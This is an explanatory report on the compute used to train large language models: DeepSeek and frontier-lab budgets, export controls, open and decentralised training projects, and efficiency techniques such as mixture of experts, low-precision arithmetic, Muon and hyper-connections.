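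Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly fifty times V4-Pro's. It puts Doubao-pro, a closed model from the Chinese company ByteDance, at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two and a half times V4-Pro's.

The factor of fifty is too large, because the rule covers only pre-training, while Epoch AI counts everything up to the finished model. After pre-training V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions, each with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate them all.

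The rule's assumption about computation per token also fails for reinforcement learning. The model generates long attempts, and each new token requires reading stored data about all the earlier ones. Epoch AI estimates that during R1's training this doubled the computation needed to generate a token, from two operations per active parameter to four. The rule also omits the extra layers that V4 uses during training to predict several tokens ahead, and any failed or abandoned runs.

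Even so, the gap needs explaining, because V4-Pro is the better model. No closed model had reached its score on the Intelligence Index before February 2026, seven months after Grok 4 appeared. If the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year, the nine months between Grok 4 and V4-Pro account for a factor of about three. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested tenfold a year, which would account for a factor of five or six. The rest must come from a mix of the compute that the rule leaves out, better methods at DeepSeek, less efficient use of compute at xAI, and whatever DeepSeek learned from other companies' models. The published numbers aren't enough to separate these causes.

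### Where the rest of the compute goes

Laboratories spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had to publish accounts because they listed on the stock market in January 2026. For each company, they estimated the cost of the final training run of every released model and divided the total by the company's spending on research computing. The last column converts that spending into the number of chips it would rent all year at $2 an hour each.

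| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Equivalent number of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 285,000 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 12,000 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 8,000 |

The companies spent the rest on experiments at various scales, on generating training data and on models they never released. If DeepSeek's final runs took a similar share of its research budget, V3 alone would imply about $25 million to $58 million of research compute. DeepSeek released other models around the same time, so its actual total was presumably larger.

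Denain and Wu asked whether companies behind the frontier can skip experiments by learning from others which ideas work. If so, these companies should be able to spend a larger share of their budgets on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's high share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Estimates this uncertain, for only three companies, are not enough to settle the question.

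These budgets also leave out the cost of serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Compute spending at the closed labs is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's spending in that quarter was about 70 times what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because MiniMax's figure is a year older and excludes the cost of serving customers, but no plausible correction would close it.

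Individual clusters differ about as much. V3 was trained on 2,048 chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even the low end of both ranges comes to 86 million GPU-hours, 31 times V3's total. xAI trained Grok 4 on its Colossus supercomputer in Memphis, which had more than 200,000 GPUs when Ukrainska Pravda published *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million*.

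Chinese companies' shortage of computing power is often most severe when they have to serve customers. Taboga reports that after releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because demand exceeded its serving capacity. Kimi K3 was also the slowest of the six models he compared, at 33 tokens per second against 73 for Claude Fable 5. A shortage of chips may be part of the reason, but Kimi K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, and large models are slow to run.

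### What the export controls do

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, when it barred Nvidia from selling the A100 and H100 there. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The United States barred the H800 too in 2023. By January 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, the H20 was the only Hopper chip that Chinese developers could still buy. The H20 has more and faster memory than the H100, which makes it well suited to running models.

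The delays between these rules helped DeepSeek. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any restriction, and DeepSeek could buy H800s until the 2023 rule. Patel and colleagues say this lag was the key to DeepSeek building such a large cluster.

The H800's slower connections made training V3 harder. V3's design sends the data for each token to several experts, most of which sit on other chips. Epoch AI estimates that the fast links between neighbouring H800s carry about 100 gigabytes per second, compared with 225 for the H100. If all the traffic had gone through the still slower network between servers, communication could have taken longer than the 55 days that pre-training lasted. DeepSeek's engineers reduced the delay by having chips calculate while data was in transit and by arranging for experts on neighbouring chips to work on the same tokens. The export controls took up DeepSeek's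 engineering time, but they also gave it a reason to develop methods that reduce communication, which other laboratories can now copy.

The number of restricted chips DeepSeek has is disputed. Patel and colleagues estimate that it has about 10,000 H100s. In a June 2025 Reuters report carried by CTV News, American officials said DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the export controls took effect, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. In September 2025, DeepSeek admitted to owning A100s, which it could have bought legally before October 2022.

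Chinese companies can also rent chips. The 2022 and 2023 rules covered chip shipments, and a Chinese company that rented time on H100s in a Southeast Asian data centre imported nothing. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax rents all of its research computing and Z.ai most of it, but they do not say where the chips are. Renting abroad depends on Nvidia being able to supply the data centres there, so limits on shipments to third countries would also affect Chinese developers.

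Domestic chips are another option, mainly for running models so far. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei showed its Ascend chips running DeepSeek-V4 on the day the model was released. Running a model is easier than training one because far fewer chips have to work together.

Chinese firms have less computing power partly because they earn less, not only because of export controls. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's best chips, most of them could not have come close to the $10 billion a quarter that Anthropic spends, although Alibaba and Tencent have other large businesses to draw on.

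### What the companies keep secret

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the training compute of any closed frontier model released in 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Outside estimates for earlier models rest on little information. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on Anthropic's comment that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". The low end is barely above the figure for V4-Pro, and the high end is about ten times as high. Epoch AI labels its estimate for the larger Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, "speculative". The Grok 4 figure also depends on an assumption about how much xAI scaled up from Grok 3.

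Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth had continued after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest run by December 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 500 times as much as V4-Pro. But growth may have slowed, because the labs now spend more on reinforcement learning and on serving customers. Open-weight developers reveal more about their training compute, since anyone can download a model and count its parameters. Estimating the compute with the rule of thumb then requires only the number of training tokens, which DeepSeek publishes.

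## What can universities, non-profits and volunteers achieve on small budgets?

DeepSeek's 2,048 chips were few by the standards of OpenAI or xAI, but more than most universities can get. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes the OLMo models, is one of the few groups outside industry that train competitive models from scratch. Smaller groups mostly adapt model weights that companies have published. Others develop training methods on tiny models or pool their machines over the internet.

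### Training from scratch

Ai2 released its flagship, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, in December 2025. All of its 32 billion parameters work on every token, and it writes out its reasoning before it answers. For Olmo 3 Think, the version just before it, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, counted 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to

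56 days × 24 hours × 1,024 GPUs × $2 ≈ $2.75 million

This is half of DeepSeek's figure for V3, and Ai2 counted more strictly. Its total includes crashes, evaluations, nine and a half days when pre-training used only half the cluster, and repeated attempts. For one fine-tuning stage, for example, Ai2 tried four settings side by side, on 256 GPUs each, and kept the best. The total leaves out salaries and method development, which Ai2 did on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Olmo 3.1 then took another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs, which adds about $226,000.

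Ettinger and colleagues compared the result with company models of about the same size.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B (Alibaba) | Gemma 3 27B (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1% | 70.9% | 22.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3% | 90.2% | 39.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5% | 67.3% | 45.0% |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 68.1% | 37.3% | 31.3% |

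Gemma 3 probably trails mostly because it does not reason at length before answering. Qwen 3 does reason at length, and Olmo roughly matches it, although Ai2 trained on about a sixth as many tokens. Alibaba released Qwen 3 in April 2025, so Ai2 was about eight months behind a company's mid-sized model. Olmo and Qwen 3 were both well below the frontier by the time Ai2 caught up.

More compute would not necessarily have produced a better model. A group of Swiss public institutions trained Apertus, a fully open 70-billion-parameter model, on about 15 trillion tokens. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, this took about 6 million GPU-hours, more than four times Ai2's total. Yet Apertus's base model scored 39.7 on Ettinger and colleagues' combined mathematics tests, against 61.9 for Olmo's. The comparison is a little unfair to Apertus, because its developers aimed to cover many languages and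 these tests are mostly in English.

Ai2 announced no larger successor between August and November 2026, but in October it released Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models. Marin, an academic project that began at Stanford University, is already training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as DeepSeek's V4-Flash. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives 1 December 2026 as the planned end of pre-training. Anyone can follow the run live, and before it finished the team published a prediction of the model's final score on a standard benchmark. The project's cash budget was small, but its total budget was not, because the foundation of Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, and his wife Lori donated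 the chips.

### What others can do with public training data

Researchers can get OLMo's weights, data and code, as well as copies of the model saved during training. The OlmoTrace tool (Ai2, 2025) finds training documents that contain text matching the model's answer, so a user can check whether the model repeated a source. A match does not prove that the document caused the answer, since the same phrase may occur in thousands of places. Heineman (2026), in *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, lists other uses of the released material, such as studying when a model learns or forgets a fact during training.

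Hidden training data can also spoil experiments on other topics. Many academics study reinforcement learning by applying it to Alibaba's Qwen models, whose training data is secret. If that data included the test questions, a model's scores can rise even when researchers reward it for the wrong things. Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments in which this made meaningless rewards work as well as correct ones. They therefore released versions of Olmo trained by reinforcement learning alone, and removed practice questions that overlapped with the earlier training text.

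Research of this kind costs far less than a flagship model. *LinMix* (2026) studies how the mix of sources in the training data affects a model. Its experiments involved more than 7,000 models with 30 to 100 million parameters each, most of them built like OLMo 2. Together they took about 6,600 GPU-hours. Testing the findings on models with 1 and 4 billion parameters took several times as much GPU time. The whole project used about 51,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $100,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, and a third of that went on preliminary work and failed jobs.

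### Adapting weights that companies have released

A group that cannot afford pre-training can adapt a model that is already trained. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and the training program usually has to store three extra numbers for each one: the latest correction and two running averages. A model that barely fits in memory for inference therefore won't fit for ordinary fine-tuning.

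Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers published in 2021, avoids most of this. The weights of a language model sit in large tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W untouched and learns a small correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + B × A

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so it holds 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold

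2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights

which is 128 times fewer. B starts out filled with zeros, so at the beginning the model behaves exactly as before. The training program then changes only A and B. The price is that the correction squeezes its input through just 16 numbers, so it can adjust the matrix only in 16 independent ways. This is often enough to teach a model a format, a style or a narrow skill, but less suitable for a large body of new knowledge.

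The original weights still have to be in memory, though they can be compressed. At four bits each, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming GPU. Amazon's Ergo takes up 550 gigabytes at the same precision, so the largest open-weight models are still too big for hobbyists to fine-tune, even with LoRA.

Adding a lot of knowledge to an existing model takes more compute, but still much less than training a new one. AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapted Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model to the languages of Southeast Asia. It continued pre-training on 200 billion tokens and then fine-tuned the model on millions of examples. *Buy versus Build an LLM* puts this at about 76,000 GPU-hours, or about $150,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The Swiss group used nearly 80 times as many GPU-hours for Apertus, which is the same size.

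Small-scale reinforcement learning can make a small model very good at one job. On 1 December 2026, Ai2 released DR Tulu 2, which searches the web repeatedly and writes up what it finds. It has only 4 billion parameters, but Ai2 says its research ability matches that of models about 100 times as large, according to Gigazine's *わずか40億パラメーターで100倍規模の大型AIモデルに匹敵する調査能力を備えた「DR Tulu 2」が登場* (2026). Search fees were one obstacle, because a single attempt at a question can take over 100 searches and a full training run can take some 10 million. For the earlier DR Tulu, these fees alone came to about $5,000 per run. Ai2 now avoids them by collecting relevant and irrelevant web pages beforehand and having the model practise on this simulated web.

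Ai2 used a similar method for MolmoWeb 2, which operates a web browser by looking at screenshots. According to a Gigazine article, reinforcement learning on real websites raised the success rate of the largest version, which has 27 billion parameters, from 64.8% to 75.3% on a benchmark of web tasks. According to the article's headline, MolmoWeb 2 outperforms Claude Opus 4.6 at complicated browser tasks. These results cover one kind of task, and a model this small would not match Claude at general work.

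### Racing to train a tiny model

Some of the most useful work on training methods comes from a public contest that costs a few dollars to enter. In May 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 45 minutes on eight H100s. The researcher Keller Jordan made that run the starting point of the NanoGPT speedrun, named after Karpathy's teaching code. Contestants race to train a model on eight H100s to an average error of 3.28 on unseen web text, which means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27. They may change the model and the training method, but not the training or test text. Because results vary between runs, they must also show over repeated attempts that an improvement isn't luck.

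The record fell from 31.4 minutes in June 2024 to about 5 minutes in November, just under 3 minutes in January 2025 and below 2.5 minutes by late 2025. At $2 per GPU-hour, the original run cost $12 and a three-minute run costs $0.80.

One of the early gains came from a new optimizer, the rule that turns the measured error into changes to the weights. In October 2024, Jordan introduced Muon, which evens out each change so that a few strong directions don't dominate it, and the record fell from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Most new optimizers in academic papers disappoint later, often because their inventors compared them with a badly tuned version of the old one. Jordan has argued that a contest guards against this, because the previous record holder had every reason to tune the old method well. Moonshot later used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

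Muon is an exception, however. A trick that saves seconds on a model with 124 million parameters may not help a model thousands of times larger, and testing that takes a large cluster. The contest also covers only pre-training on web text, so it offers little guidance on reinforcement learning, where companies now use more of their compute.

Universities also use Karpathy's code for teaching. In one case study in the textbook by van Duijn and colleagues, students use his nanochat to build a small chatbot, from splitting text into tokens to deploying the finished model.

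### Training across the internet

Projects that train over the internet try to replace the cluster, and their main obstacle is communication. In a data centre, each group of chips calculates corrections to the weights from its own share of the text, and the groups average their corrections after every step. For a model with 72 billion weights, a full set of corrections takes up 288 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second would take almost six hours.

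Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run that got around this. Each participant held a complete copy of the model and trained it alone for 30 steps before sharing the total change. The software split that change into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The software also saved what it had left out and added most of it to the next round's change, so small but persistent corrections eventually got through. Participants computed for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging results, so their chips were busy about 94% of the time.

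The connections were probably faster than the paper suggests. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits per second, but each participant's compressed update was about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them at that speed would take ten minutes. The 70 seconds fit a connection about eight times faster, which would be the speed if the paper meant megabytes rather than megabits. The participants were not hobbyists, since each needed at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, in a server that costs several hundred thousand dollars. At least 70 took part over the whole run, and an average of 17 contributed to each round.

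Anyone with the hardware could join and earn rewards, so some participants might have sent in useless updates. To check, the organisers tested whether an update reduced the model's error on small samples of text. If it helped more on random text than on the participant's assigned text, they marked the participant down, since this suggested copying from someone else.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Llama 2 scored slightly higher on several other tests. This is a good result for training over the internet, but Llama 2 was released in July 2023. An earlier internet-trained model, Consilience 40B from Nous Research, scored 24.2% on MMLU, where random guessing would score about 25%.

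Hobbyists' own GPUs have achieved less so far. *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes a run on 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, whose owners joined and left as they liked. Each machine handled only one stage of the model and passed its results on, so none had to store the whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) points out that communication matters relatively less in this method as models grow, because the computing in each stage grows faster than the data passed along. The 330-machine run took 40 days to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. At the speed Ettinger and colleagues report for their smaller model, Ai2's cluster could have done the same work in less than a day.

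The table compares these runs by the rule of thumb for pre-training.

| Model | Trained by | Approximate FLOP | DeepSeek-V4-Pro used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | mostly consumer GPUs, over the internet | 2.6 × 10²² | 380 times as much |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | invited participants, over the internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 34 times |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | anyone with eight B200s, over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 20 times |
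| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | Ai2, one cluster | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 9 times |
| Marin 535B (2026, planned) | Marin, donated compute | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 4 times |
| Apertus-70B (2025) | Swiss public institutions | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 times |

0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, claims to have trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025. The evidence is weak because the claim comes from a press release, in which the company only promised to publish weights after a new training run.

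Closed models are much further away. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts the largest internet-trained models before Covenant at about a thousandth of the compute of models such as Grok 4, and Covenant is at about the same level. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* reports Epoch AI's finding that the compute in decentralised runs has grown twentyfold a year, against fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates held, the gap would close in about five years. That is unlikely, because growth from almost nothing is easy and later runs would need thousands of owners of expensive chips to join. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that techniques that reduce communication also help large firms spread one training run over several of their own data centres.

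### How much depends on the companies

Small groups have the most influence on methods. The Muon optimizer began as a cheap experiment and was later used to train a trillion-parameter model, and studies of training data can inform much larger runs. The best-funded public projects can only just manage pre-training at the scale of DeepSeek's best models. Runs on the scale of Grok 4 and the hardware to serve millions of users are far out of their reach.

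Groups that adapt existing models depend most on companies continuing to publish weights. Even Ai2, which has its own fully open models, built DR Tulu 2 on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. Ai2 also relies on outside money and hardware. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA together awarded $152 million to an Ai2-led project on open AI for science, about as much as MiniMax spent on research computing in one year.

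If companies stopped publishing weights, researchers could still use and adapt those already released, but these would fall further behind the newest models each month. Researchers who wanted newer weights would have to turn to models like Olmo and Marin. The speedrun would continue, since its contestants start from random weights and need only eight rented GPUs.

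## Which techniques make training cheaper?

Much of what the public knows about training large models cheaply comes from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which publish their methods. These methods act on different parts of the rule of thumb for training compute, C ≈ 6 × N × D. Mixture of experts lowers N, the number of weights that work on each token. Low-precision arithmetic makes each of the C operations cheaper. The Muon optimizer, multi-token prediction and hyper-connections help the model learn more from each token, so it needs fewer training tokens (D). Reinforcement learning, which the rule does not cover, can be made cheaper in other ways.

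The evidence for these methods is uneven. For some, a developer trained two models that differed only in that method. For others, the developer changed many things at once and reports only that the new model is better.

### Mixture of experts

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and about 3% of them (49 billion) are active for any one token. Each of its 61 layers has 384 experts, of which the router picks six per token, plus a shared one. An expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072 weights, about 66 million in all. That gives

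385 experts × 61 layers × 66 million ≈ 1.55 trillion weights stored

7 experts × 61 layers × 66 million ≈ 28 billion weights active

The other 21 billion active weights are mostly in attention, the part of each layer that looks up earlier tokens.

DeepSeek uses many small experts because they allow more combinations. Its router picks six of 384 experts for each token, which gives about 4.3 trillion possible combinations. With 192 experts of twice the size and three active per token, the model would need the same memory and compute, but the router would have only about 1.2 million combinations to choose from. The shared expert can learn what is useful for every token, such as basic grammar, so the other experts don't each have to learn it.

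Small experts require more communication, because a smaller expert does less work for the same amount of traffic between chips. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the chips do 6,144 operations for every byte they send. For V3, DeepSeek already had chips calculate while data was in transit. For V4, it split the experts into waves, so a chip calculates one wave while receiving the data for the next. This made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with good software without the overlap, and up to 1.96 times as fast in cases such as generating answers for reinforcement learning.

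The router must also spread the work evenly. An expert that gets more tokens early in training improves faster and then attracts still more tokens, while others barely improve. Other chips also sit idle while those holding the popular experts finish their work. Developers used to add a penalty for imbalance, called an auxiliary loss, to the error that training reduces. This works, but it pushes the model to use the experts evenly even when that makes its predictions worse.

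DeepSeek avoids most of this with a correction that affects only the choice of experts. If sᵢ is the router's score for expert i and bᵢ the correction, then the model

picks the six experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ

and weights their outputs by sᵢ alone

After each training step, the software lowers bᵢ by 0.001 for every overloaded expert and raises it by 0.001 for every underused one. Suppose a token's score is 0.620 for an overloaded expert and 0.615 for an underused one. After three steps the corrected scores are 0.617 and 0.618, and the token goes to the underused expert. V4 keeps an auxiliary loss, with a weight of only 0.0001, to stop a single document from using the same few experts throughout.

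Moonshot went further with Kimi K3, which has 896 experts per layer and activates 16 for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes replacing the fixed step with quantile balancing. The software uses the distribution of tokens' scores for each expert to calculate the correction that would give that expert an equal share of the tokens (16/896, or 1.8%), so developers have no step size to tune. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* adds that Moonshot proved the method can in theory reach perfect balance. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot also reduced data traffic by sending the specialised experts a compressed version of each token's data, while the shared experts still work at full width.

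Training can still become unstable when the experts are balanced. While training V4, DeepSeek saw sudden jumps in the error, and going back to an earlier copy of the model only delayed the next jump. The jumps always came with extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and routing seemed to make them worse. DeepSeek limited certain values inside the experts to a range of −10 to 10. It also used a slightly older copy of the weights to choose the experts for each token. This slowed training by about 20%, so DeepSeek did it only for a while after a jump. DeepSeek says it can't yet fully explain why either fix works.

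DeepSeek did not train an ordinary model alongside V4 to measure how much computation mixture of experts saved. V4-Pro uses only 3% of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token, but the saving is smaller than that figure suggests because an ordinary model could match V4-Pro with fewer weights.

### Arithmetic with fewer bits

Developers used to do most training arithmetic in 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers (FP8) need half the memory and half the traffic between chips, and recent Nvidia chips multiply them about twice as fast. However, rounding errors can build up over a run of several weeks.

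DeepSeek trained V3 largely in FP8, an 8-bit number format, and kept the most sensitive steps in higher precision. It reported that the training loss stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's, which is good evidence that FP8 does little harm. FP8 speeds up training because the hardware does 8-bit arithmetic faster than 16-bit.

Four-bit numbers (FP4) are much coarser. The format that DeepSeek and Moonshot use can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Each block of 32 weights shares a scale that multiplies these values to fit the weights. With a scale of 1/128, a weight of 0.0200 is rounded to 3/128, or 0.0234, an error of 17%.

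A model trained without rounding errors may get worse when its weights are rounded afterwards. DeepSeek therefore applied quantization-aware training to V4 after pre-training. The software keeps a 32-bit master copy of each expert's weights. At every step, it rounds them to FP4, converts the result to FP8 and runs the model with it. It then updates the master copy as if no rounding had taken place. The weights gradually settle at values that still work after rounding. Moonshot did the same with K3 from fine-tuning onwards.

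Storing V4-Pro's expert weights in FP4 instead of FP8 mainly saves memory, reducing their size from about 1.6 terabytes to 0.8. It doesn't speed up the arithmetic, because current chips multiply FP4 weights by FP8 activations (the numbers that pass between layers) no faster than they multiply two FP8 numbers. DeepSeek estimates that future hardware could do this a third more efficiently. Inference still speeds up somewhat because the chips load less data from memory. Faster inference also helps reinforcement learning, where the model has to write many answers.

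### Muon

Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun, evens out the strong and weak directions in each weight update. The usual optimizer, AdamW, adjusts each weight based on its own past gradients and doesn't account for how the weights work together as a matrix.

Any matrix M can be written as

M = U × Σ × Vᵀ

where U and V only rotate and Σ holds the strength of each direction. Muon replaces every strength with 1 and keeps U × Vᵀ. If the changes are 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon makes both 1. Leaving out some refinements, each training step is

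M ← 0.95 × M + G

O ← M with all strengths set to 1

W ← W − step size × O

where G is the newly measured correction and W the weights. The running total M smooths out noise between steps. Muon needs only this one running total per weight, while AdamW needs two.

Calculating U, Σ and V exactly is slow on a GPU, so Muon gets close to the result with plain matrix multiplications. It first scales M so that no strength exceeds 1, then repeatedly applies a formula that changes each strength s to

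a × s + b × s³ + c × s⁵

DeepSeek runs eight rounds with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, then two with a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5. A direction with a strength of 0.01 rises to 0.034, 0.118, 0.400 and 1.093 in the first four rounds, then varies between about 0.7 and 1.1 in the next four. The last two rounds bring it to 1.006 and then 1.00002. A direction that starts at 1 also ends at 1, so the formula removes the hundredfold difference between the two.

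In a 2025 paper, Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot made the first strong case for using the Muon optimizer on large models. Their scaling experiments indicated that Muon needed only about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same quality. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot had to add weight decay (a constant slight shrinking of the weights) and adjust the size of the update for each matrix. It then trained Moonlight, a model with 3 billion active parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. In fine-tuning, Muon did only about as well as AdamW.

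NVIDIA's tests also favor Muon, but they don't confirm the factor of two. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares the optimizers on two mixture-of-experts models with 3 and 8 billion active parameters. Batch size is the number of tokens a model processes between updates. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the normal batch size and kept improving with larger batches, while AdamW did not. Larger batches let more chips share the work. But these runs took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/190 of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro took.

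Muon's calculation adds little compute in principle. *Dion* (2025) cites a theoretical overhead of 0.5% for a run the size of Llama 3's largest, but notes that the software of the time had a higher overhead because it repeated much of the work on many chips. Large matrices are the main difficulty. Mixture-of-experts models have mostly small ones, which according to *Dion3* (2026) is one reason Moonshot succeeded with Muon on a trillion-parameter model. The way Moonshot divided the work among chips also happened to suit Muon. A developer with a different design might save less.

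Muon can also destabilise training. Attention gives each earlier token a score, and with Muon these scores can grow out of control. Moonshot shrinks the responsible weights whenever the scores get too large, and *Kimi K2* (2025) reports no jump in the error over 15.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek instead normalises the numbers that go into the scores. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reports another side effect. In DeepSeek-V4's first three layers, a fixed formula assigns each token to its experts, rather than a learned router.

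Moonshot extended Muon again for K3 to treat each attention head, one of the parallel lookups within a layer, as a separate matrix. Moonshot says this lets the heads learn more adaptively. DeepSeek says Muon made V4 learn faster and more stably. Neither company backs its claim with a comparison run on the large model.

### Predicting two tokens at once

With multi-token prediction, an extra layer predicts the token after the next one. Training then reduces

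error on the next token + 0.3 × error on the token after it

DeepSeek trains V4 with an extra layer whose prediction error pushes the model to prepare for what comes later in the sentence. DeepSeek lowers the weight on this error from 0.3 to 0.1 near the end of training, when the next token matters most. V4-Pro has 61 other layers, so this one adds perhaps 1.6% to the compute. A developer can drop it after training or use it to speed up inference.

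For V3, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, each with and without multi-token prediction, and most benchmark scores were higher with it. V4 uses it unchanged. The technique probably saves compute, but DeepSeek has not said how much more compute would have produced the same gain without it.

### Keeping deep models stable

A model passes each token's data through its layers one after another. In the standard design, each layer adds its result to what it received:

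output = input + result of the layer

Residual connections carry each layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, so even a model with dozens of layers can learn. Hyper-connections, which researchers at ByteDance introduced in 2024, replace this single stream with several, usually four, and mix them between layers with a small learned matrix. Each layer still works at the original width, so the model gets more ways to pass information along with little extra computation.

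Because the mixing repeats at every layer, small increases in signal strength can compound. If each mixing step made the signal 14% stronger, the signal would be about 3,000 times as strong after 61 layers. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, measured peaks of this size in a 27-billion-parameter model at DeepSeek. The model's error jumped after about 12,000 training steps.

Their fix is to allow only mixing matrices that are doubly stochastic, which means that no entry is negative and every row and every column adds up to 1. For two streams, an example is

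| | from stream 1 | from stream 2 |
|---|---|---|
| to stream 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| to stream 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A doubly stochastic matrix has no negative entries, and each of its rows and columns adds up to 1. If one with rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) mixes two streams carrying 10 and 2, they then carry 8.4 and 3.6. Because each row adds up to 1, every new value is a weighted average of the old ones and can't be larger than the largest of them. Because each column adds up to 1, the total stays at 12. Multiplying two doubly stochastic matrices gives another one, so these limits hold at any depth. They also hold for the corrections that travel backwards through the model in training.

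To get such a matrix, the software makes all entries positive, then divides each column and each row by its sum, and repeats the divisions 20 times. The result is approximate. The largest gain across the whole model was about 1.6, down from nearly 3,000.

Xie and colleagues trained the same 27-billion-parameter model in three versions, which makes this one of the cleaner experiments in the field.

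| Test | Standard connections | Free hyper-connections | Constrained hyper-connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

Most of the gain comes from having several streams, and the constraint mainly makes them safe to use. The advantage shrank only slightly as the models grew from 3 to 27 billion parameters. Training took 6.7% longer, even with special GPU code written by DeepSeek. V4-Pro, which uses the technique, is about 60 times as large as the biggest model in the experiment. For models of that size, Xie and colleagues say only in general terms that in-house runs agreed with these results.

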